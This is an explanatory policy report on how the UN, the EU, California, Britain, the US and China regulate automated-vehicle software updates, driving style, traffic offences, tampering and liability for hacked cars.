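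One authority can issue the certificate for a manufacturer's update process and another can approve the vehicle. A 2026 proposal would have required a single authority to do both, but industry groups objected that manufacturers would then need two or three approvals of the same management system. Their concern about duplication is reasonable, but under the present arrangement the officials who audited a company's update process may not know how its cars drove when they were approved.

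### An update that shortens the accepted gap

Suppose a company has a fleet of robotaxis approved under No. 185. When turning across oncoming traffic, its cars wait until the next oncoming car is at least 6 s away, and they need 4 s to clear the lane. The company wants to cut the minimum gap to 5 s. With traffic at 50 km/h, the oncoming car would be about 69 m away instead of 83 m, and the spare time would fall from 2 s to 1 s.

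The safety management system requires the company's engineers to assess the risk. They run the new policy in simulation and check the safety case's claim about turning. They may find that collisions remain rare, and that fewer cars get stuck at junctions and annoy the drivers behind. The rules don't forbid the shorter gap as such, so the engineers could honestly conclude that the car still drives like a competent and careful person.

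Regulation 156 then requires the company to decide whether the change affects the approval. If the approved documents state a minimum gap of 6 s, the change would make them wrong, and the company would have to go to the authority before releasing the update. If they say only that the car "accepts a safe gap", the company could record that the approval still holds and release the update. The authority might see that record at its next audit, by which time the cars could have been driving with the shorter gap for months.

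Regulation 155 would raise no obstacle, because the company signs the update itself and no attacker is involved.

The company must tell the vehicle's user about an over-the-air update, including its purpose and any changes to the vehicle's functions. The user of a private car is normally its owner, who might read "smoother turns at busy junctions" without realising that the safety margin has halved. A robotaxi's user can be the fleet operator, which may be the same company. Passengers, cyclists and oncoming drivers would not receive a notice.

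Monitoring could reveal the effect later. Suppose the fleet makes 10,000 of these turns a day, and the number that force an oncoming driver to brake hard rises from one a day before the update to three a day after it. Over 30 days, the count rises from 30 to 90, which the company should easily see in its cars' sensor data. If one in 1,000 of these events ends in a collision, collisions rise from roughly one every three years to one a year. An authority that looked only at collisions could take years to distinguish this increase from bad luck.

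In October 2026 the European Commission presented the UN working group with measures of danger that do not depend on collisions, using data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a US study of everyday driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means it ranks a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. Manufacturers would still need thresholds for reporting, and the working group has left such measures for its next phase.

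A company could also avoid attention by making the change in five updates of 0.2 s each, since each update would look minor compared with the one before it. An authority could prevent this by comparing every update with the version it originally approved, and by requiring the safety case to state the accepted gaps as numbers.

Learned driving policies make this harder, because retraining can shorten the gap without anyone editing a number. Japan told the working group that such systems offer limited insight into their decisions, and that investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause. It proposed discussing whether these systems need specific requirements. The Netherlands proposed an audited management system for AI, partly so that not every model update would need a new approval. That would allow faster repairs but make regulators rely more on the company's judgement.

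The next phase of the UN work covers update thresholds, adaptive software parameters and end-to-end AI. The group begins on 7 December 2026 in The Hague and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. For at least the first year or two of No. 185, manufacturers and national authorities will probably have to decide case by case which changes in driving style are large enough to need approval.

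### Tesla's profiles and Regulation 171

Regulation No. 171 covers supervised driver assistance, in which the driver remains responsible. A system that starts a manoeuvre itself "shall be designed to follow the national traffic rules", according to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex. If the driver starts the manoeuvre, the system only assists.

The regulation uses the phrase "designed to" for requirements that are difficult to verify by testing performance directly, so an authority may instead examine the design, such as the control strategies. A single rolling stop would therefore not automatically prove a violation, but software that engineers had written to roll through stop signs, like Tesla's in 2020, would clearly fail.

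It is less clear whether Tesla's Mad Max profile fits the regulation. A driver who selects it asks to go faster, but the software then chooses each lane change and speed. If the software starts these manoeuvres, it should be designed to follow traffic rules whichever profile the driver selected. The speed offset in Tesla's Dutch manual fits the regulation better, because the driver decides how far to depart from the speed limit.

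The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026. Tesla also relied on Article 39 of the EU's approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology that does not fit existing rules. The manufacturer must show that the technology is at least as safe as the rules require. Until the European Commission authorises the exemption, the approval is provisional and applies only in the country that granted it, although other countries may accept it. Finland and Denmark could therefore allow the software while a wider European decision was pending.

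An owner in those countries can therefore have software that went through an approval process, while a US owner gets whatever Tesla releases. But Regulation No. 171 does not require the evidence that No. 185 requires for a driverless car, so a carmaker that wanted to sell an aggressive profile would face fewer requirements if it kept a human at the wheel.

### The United States and China

The United States voted for the Global Technical Regulation but does not have to adopt it. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party should begin a national process to incorporate some or all of such a regulation, and give written reasons if it decides it cannot. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own rules.

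One obstacle is that federal law requires US vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they need a test they can apply themselves. "Competent and careful" is not such a test, and someone has to judge a safety case. NHTSA could require companies to prepare a safety case, but it would need a legal way to impose the requirement and staff who could review the results.

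The United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In February, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. NHTSA is also updating its guidance and opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026. Possible chapters of the guidance cover safety cases, obeying the laws of different jurisdictions and monitoring after release. The guidance will be voluntary, so a US company could still sell cars that don't follow it.

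China has moved faster, publishing a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026 for cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. New models must comply from 1 July 2027 and all models from 1 July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry said in June that the country's standards would build on the UN text and add more detailed technical requirements, as well as user training to prevent misuse.

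The Chinese standard requires a Level 3 car to be able to change lanes as it brings itself to a safer state after the human fails to take over. The car therefore need not always stop where it is. This addresses part of the danger seen in Wuhan, where robotaxis stopped on elevated roads. If the driving computer failed completely, the car would still need a backup that could change lanes.

### Fleets from different makers

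None of these rules specifically requires regulators to check how one manufacturer's fleet behaves among another's. Approval under No. 185 concerns one manufacturer's system at a time. Draft guidance says that other road users in tests should show a sufficiently broad range of real-world behaviour. On streets full of robotaxis, that range could include the behaviour of rival robotaxis, but a manufacturer has no right to a competitor's software.

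Two driving policies that each work well among human drivers can interact badly. Suppose one company's cars keep 30 m behind the car ahead at 20 m/s, and another company's cars move into any gap longer than 25 m. A 5 m car that moves into the middle of the 30 m gap leaves about 12.5 m in front of it and behind it. The car behind slows to restore its 30 m, and the next car from the second company moves in. Both companies could show that their cars avoid collisions and obey the law, even though the first company's passengers lose time and the traffic behind them keeps braking.

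The ban on unreasonable disruption is the closest thing to a rule on conflicts between different companies' cars, but an authority would have to decide which company caused the disruption. A company whose cars cut in could blame the other for leaving too much room. Regulators could learn more by running both companies' driving policies in the same simulator before the fleets meet on the road. That would require the companies to share their software in a protected form, or at least to let an independent laboratory run it.

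Two other UN projects could help indirectly. One would let organisations share information about traffic scenarios, so that a conflict one company discovers could become a test for others. The other is a Japanese proposal for lamps that show when a car is driving itself. In surveys in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany, about 70% of respondents supported making this visible from outside. The lamps could help police tell whom to hold responsible, but they could also help other drivers, and other companies' software, tell which cars are likely to give way. The work list for the next phase includes remote assistance, connectivity and priority vehicles, but has no item on how fleets from different manufacturers interact.

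## Who answers for a driverless car's traffic offences in Britain and California

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn but could not ticket anyone, because the car had no driver. Since July 2026, Californian police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice instead. The notice carries no fine, but the state can restrict a company's permit, and in November 2026 it banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Under a 2024 British law, a company will be responsible for how its cars drive and could face a penalty for a single offence, but the main provisions were not yet in force in June 2026.

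### The San Bruno stop

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025), officers looking for drunk drivers saw a Waymo car turn illegally at a traffic light. They found the driver's seat empty and told Waymo about the "glitch". Officials had interpreted California law as allowing traffic tickets only for an actual driver. Arizona and Texas had changed their laws years earlier so that officers could cite the vehicle's registered owner.

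California's gap applied to moving violations but not to parking. San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, with fines totalling $957,008, according to *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). The fines averaged about $115 per ticket, whereas Waymo was fined nothing when its cars ran red lights. The fines do not seem to have solved the parking problem. Waymo received 4,178 tickets in all of 2025 and 4,131 in the first six and a half months of 2026, although its fleet also grew.

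### California's notices of noncompliance

California's legislature had already passed a remedy, Assembly Bill 1777, in 2024. The original bill would have let police ticket self-driving cars, but late amendments weakened it. Peter Finn of the Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, compared the result to getting "a courtesy note instead of an expensive ticket".

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits that driverless cars need in the state, sets out the detailed rules in *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an alleged violation has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice records the offence, the time and place, the number plate and confirmation that the automated driving system was engaged. The manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within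 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent because the driving looked dangerous.

The DMV can then demand camera footage, sensor data and the software's steering and braking commands. It can also ask the company to identify every similar incident and the software version involved. This could reveal much more than an ordinary ticket, which concerns one car at one junction. The DMV can also ask for information after a credible report from the public or a video online, even if no officer saw the incident.

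The DMV may restrict or suspend a manufacturer's permit if the manufacturer cannot correct a problem or its cars keep breaking the rules, a spokesman explains in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. The restrictions can include a smaller fleet, a smaller area, shorter hours or a human in each car. No set number of notices triggers them. There appears to be no public count of the notices issued since July, so it is hard to tell how often police use them.

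The rules are better suited to clear violations than to aggressive driving. A manufacturer must get a new approval before it raises its cars' top speed by more than 15 mph or sends them onto new types of road, but the list of changes that need approval does not include a more assertive driving style. When companies apply for a permit, they must report hard braking during tests. Once the cars are in service, regular reports on robotaxis cover collisions, cars that get stuck and miles driven, but not hard braking.

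Manufacturers must also certify that they have designed their system to obey traffic law, "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the vehicle's occupants or other road users. Swerving across a double yellow line to avoid a child clearly fits this exception. Crossing the line to get round a delivery truck, as Waymo's cars do, fits less well, because waiting behind the truck is usually safe. Waymo would probably rely instead on its argument that the law also forbids obstructing traffic.

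The new rules also cover cars that get in the way of emergency crews. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to order their cars out. During the power failure of December 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers spent nearly three hours on the phone to Waymo.

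### The freeway ban of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in a "traffic break". An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

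On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* quotes the DMV's finding that these operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. This finding allowed the DMV to restrict Waymo's permit at once, without the 30 days' notice it normally has to give.

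Waymo had paused its freeway rides after similar incidents in the spring, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars. Their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year. The DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions. Incidents with school buses had also continued after Waymo announced a remedy.

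Waymo had issued two more recalls by 30 November, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026). An open federal recall of the automated driving system gives the DMV another reason to suspend the affected cars immediately.

Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets but kept carrying passengers on city streets and testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The ban was still in place in mid-November and will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

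The reports describe the construction-zone entries as failures to recognise closures, not as deliberate rule-bending, and Waymo had nothing to gain by driving passengers into roadworks. The cause of the traffic-break incident is less clear. The software may have failed to recognise what the officers were doing, or it may have treated their vehicles as slow traffic to overtake. In the second case, a policy of overtaking slow vehicles that was reasonable in ordinary traffic would have been dangerous there.

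The DMV acted six days after the first November incident, whereas NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's traffic violations has been open for more than a year. One reason is that the DMV can restrict a permit as soon as it finds a hazard, while NHTSA must show that a vehicle has a defect before it can order a recall.

### Britain's authorised companies

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a car that can drive itself "safely and legally" without anyone monitoring it. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to meet this test. The company must be reputable, financially sound and competent to do the job. If nobody in the car is ready to take over, a licensed operator must deal with problems during the journey.

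A person in the driver's seat while the system drives is a "user-in-charge". They are not liable for how the car drives, so the system's speeding would not be their offence. They still have duties unrelated to how the car drives, and they become responsible for the driving again if they fail to take over within the time allowed after a request.

Under the Act, a car drives "legally" if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The Act gives no number for this risk, so a car could pass the test even if everyone expected it to break a traffic rule occasionally. This is sensible, because no system will be perfect, but it leaves the transport secretary to decide how much rule-bending is acceptable.

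The law is stricter after authorisation. A car commits an infraction if it does something that would be an offence, or incur a penalty charge, with a person in control. The transport secretary can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation after a single infraction, without proof of intent. Careless driving is also an offence in Britain, and is judged by how a competent and careful driver would behave. Following too closely or pushing into a queue could therefore count as an infraction even if the car breaks no specific rule.

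The transport secretary can choose among several milder sanctions for an infraction:

| Sanction | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Compliance notice | Take specified steps to make similar infractions less likely |
| Redress notice | Put right or compensate for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance to road users |
| Monetary penalty | Pay a sum up to a maximum that regulations will set, possibly based on turnover |

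The toughest penalties are for misleading the regulator. A company commits an offence if it gives false safety information or fails to provide safety information that regulations or an official notice require. An individual convicted of this can be jailed for up to five years. If someone then dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that the information would have warned about, the maximum is 14 years.

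If a company commits one of these offences, people inside it can be guilty too. Regulations may require the company to name an individual responsible for the information, and that person is also guilty unless they took all reasonable precautions. So is a senior manager who agrees to the offence or knowingly allows it. A lie like Volkswagen's about its software update would be a crime under this law if it concerned how safely an authorised car drives.

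The offences would not automatically cover a company that quietly made its cars more assertive. Safety information includes anything that would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the car is likely to drive, and cutting the gap the car accepts in traffic from six seconds to five could well qualify. But staying silent would be an offence only if the company had a duty to report the change. Much will depend on regulations the government has not yet made.

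None of these powers was in force in June 2026. Parliament must also approve a statement of safety principles before the government can authorise any car.

### Tampering with an authorised car

Two changes to British tampering law took effect on 1 January 2026. The existing offence of tampering with a vehicle's brakes or other mechanism now covers automated driving equipment and its software. The offence of fitting or supplying dangerous or unsuitable parts now also covers software, including software that merely interacts with the car.

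The first change follows a 2022 joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the official bodies that advise on law reform. They recommended clarifying that tampering includes interfering with software, and creating a more serious offence for interference that leads to death or serious injury. Parliament created the more serious offence, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, for someone whose dangerous interference makes an authorised car commit an infraction that kills or seriously injures a person. The offence was not yet in force in June 2026 and does not extend to Scotland.

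The tampering offence is mainly useful against strangers, because it applies only to people who act without lawful authority or reasonable cause, and an owner usually has authority to work on their own car. The offence concerning unsuitable parts is better suited to an owner who installs dangerous software or a business that sells it. South Korea's law is broader and also covers owners who alter their own cars.

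An owner can also lose their protection as user-in-charge by deliberately interfering with the car so that the system runs outside the places and conditions it is authorised for, much as the Tesla unlocking devices did. This exception does not expressly cover an owner who shortens the car's following distance within those limits. That owner might still be guilty of using a car in a dangerous state if the danger would have been obvious to a careful user when they switched the system on. A court might also decide that the altered car no longer counted as an authorised vehicle.

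The tampering offence would not stop a manufacturer from releasing a more aggressive update, so the regulator would have to rely on the authorisation and the sanctions for infractions.

### The draft safety principles

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, sets out ten draft principles for consultation. They set the standard at that of "careful and competent human drivers", much as the UN rules do. The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions, partly because early British fleets will be too small to produce reliable statistics.

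Principle 1 is that self-driving cars should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, the official guide for British road users. The Code includes advice that is not law in itself, such as leaving a gap of at least two seconds on faster roads. A car that left only one second would depart from the principle, and the transport secretary would have to take this into account when deciding whether to authorise it. Compliance with most of the other principles is much harder to measure.

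Under several of the principles, cars should behave predictably, signal clearly what they are about to do and drive considerately around pedestrians, cyclists and others at particular risk. They should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, so a good overall crash rate would not be enough if a company's cars had become more dangerous for cyclists.

Principle 10 could discourage rule-bending that software learns from people. Under it, a company that compares its cars with human drivers, or uses human driving data to show that its cars are safe, should use data representing drivers who are sober and attentive and who "follow traffic rules". The company could not easily defend rolling stops by pointing out that most people make them.

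The draft does not settle whether a car may break a rule for safety. Principle 1 has no exception like California's, but under Principle 3 cars should take "contextually appropriate action" to avoid harm. Responses to an earlier call for evidence contained the same tension, describing careful driving as both obeying all traffic laws and judging risks in context. If an ambulance comes up behind a car at a red light, drivers should let it pass under the Highway Code while still obeying traffic signs, so a car that edged over the line to make room would break Principle 1. The transport secretary could choose not to punish this, but the software's designers need to know in advance what the car should do.

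Some apparent conflicts disappear because the law already contains exceptions. British drivers may cross a solid white centre line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear, so a robotaxi stuck behind a delivery van could often go round it legally.

The call for evidence drew 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Some respondents thought "careful and competent" too low a standard for machines, while industry respondents said nobody had given a measurable definition of a higher one. One respondent warned that a higher standard might make human drivers more aggressive if the cars drove too cautiously, as the hawk-dove model would predict. According to the Department for Transport's summary of the responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), some respondents wanted companies to report near misses as well as crashes. They worried that the cars might not record minor incidents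 or that companies might choose not to report them. Compulsory reports of near misses would also help the regulator detect aggressive driving.

### One rolling stop in 1,000

Suppose a company has 1,000 driverless cars, each of which comes to 100 stop signs a day. If the cars stop properly 99.9% of the time and roll through the rest, they make 100 rolling stops a day, or 36,500 a year. If police officers see one in every 1,000 of these, they will see about 37 a year, while the company's own data could show all 36,500.

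In California, those 37 sightings could lead to 37 notices to the manufacturer and no fines. The DMV could then ask about every similar incident and find out how many there were. In Britain, with the Act in force, the police could report what they saw, and regulations could require the company to share its data routinely. The authorised company would answer for all 36,500 infractions, although no person or company would get a criminal conviction for the rolling stops themselves.

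| | California | Britain, with the Act in force |
|---|---|---|
| Who is likely to notice | Police, the public and the manufacturer | The same, and the regulator if the company must share its data |
| Who answers for the driving | The manufacturer | The authorised company |
| Response to one rolling stop | A notice, and possibly a demand for data | Any of the sanctions, including a penalty or suspension |
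| Response to a continuing pattern | Restriction or suspension of the permit | The same sanctions, probably heavier |
| Response to false safety information | Immediate suspension is possible | Prosecution of the company and responsible individuals |

Ordinary fines would do little to deter the company. If California charged $250 for each rolling stop that an officer saw, the company would pay about $9,000 a year, far less than Waymo pays for parking in San Francisco. A British penalty could be much larger. A company fined 1% of a £500 million turnover would pay £5 million, or £137 for each of the 36,500 rolling stops.

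The size of the penalty needed depends on why the cars make rolling stops. If engineers programmed the behaviour to save time, they would have little reason to keep it, because 36,500 rolling stops at 1.25 seconds each would save the whole fleet less than 13 hours a year. But if the behaviour came from a learned driving policy, the company might have to retrain and retest it, which could cost far more than $9,000. The threat of losing part of its permit would give the company a much stronger reason to do so.

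Intent also affects what regulators could do. A company that deliberately programmed rolling stops in California would have falsely certified that its design obeyed traffic law, and misrepresenting safety information is grounds for immediate suspension. NHTSA could also press for a recall, as it apparently did with Tesla in 2022. If the rolling stops were unintentional, the certification might still be true, because it concerns how the company designed the system.

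A British regulator would have to decide whether one rolling stop in 1,000 is an "acceptably low risk". Principle 10 suggests comparing the cars with drivers who follow the rules, though many human drivers probably roll through stops more often. The regulator might reasonably allow rolling stops at empty junctions while the company worked on a fix, and suspend the cars if they also rolled through stops when pedestrians were nearby.

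### Who pays when a hacked car causes harm

If an attacker takes over a car and it injures someone, the attacker is the obvious person to sue, but the victim may never find out who it was, and few hackers could pay the damages for a serious injury.

Britain deals with this mainly through an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim first. It can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as a manufacturer that left a known security flaw unfixed. The victim does not have to identify the hacker or prove that the manufacturer was careless.

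The outcome would be less certain if the hacker steered the car directly. The 2018 Act covers a vehicle that no individual is controlling, so an insurer might argue that a car under a hacker's remote control was not driving itself. The Act would more clearly cover a car whose own software braked or turned because of a backdoor.

If an owner alters the software in a way the policy forbids and the alteration causes a crash, the insurer may refuse to pay for the owner's own injuries. The insurer would still compensate an injured pedestrian, but could then claim the money back from the owner. The same applies to an owner who fails to install an update they know, or should know, is critical for safety.

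California has no equivalent rule that makes an insurer pay first when an automated car causes a crash. The DMV requires manufacturers to certify that their cars meet industry standards for resisting cyberattacks, and to show that they can pay damages for crashes their cars cause. State law sets the minimum at $5 million. So the money should be available, but the victim may first have to show that the company was negligent or that its product was defective. The company could reply that it took reasonable precautions and that a criminal caused the harm.

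The damages from an attack on a whole fleet could exceed the required cover. If an attack caused 50 crashes with average damages of $1 million, the total would be $50 million, ten times California's minimum. Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, could pay that, but a smaller company might go bankrupt and leave some victims with little or nothing.

A regulator could also sanction a company over a hacking attack. Under the British Act, a car that runs a red light while its automated system is engaged commits an infraction even if a hacker made it do so. The regulator could then order the authorised company to repair the weakness, compensate other road users or pay a penalty. This gives the company a reason to invest in security even when an insurer pays the victims.
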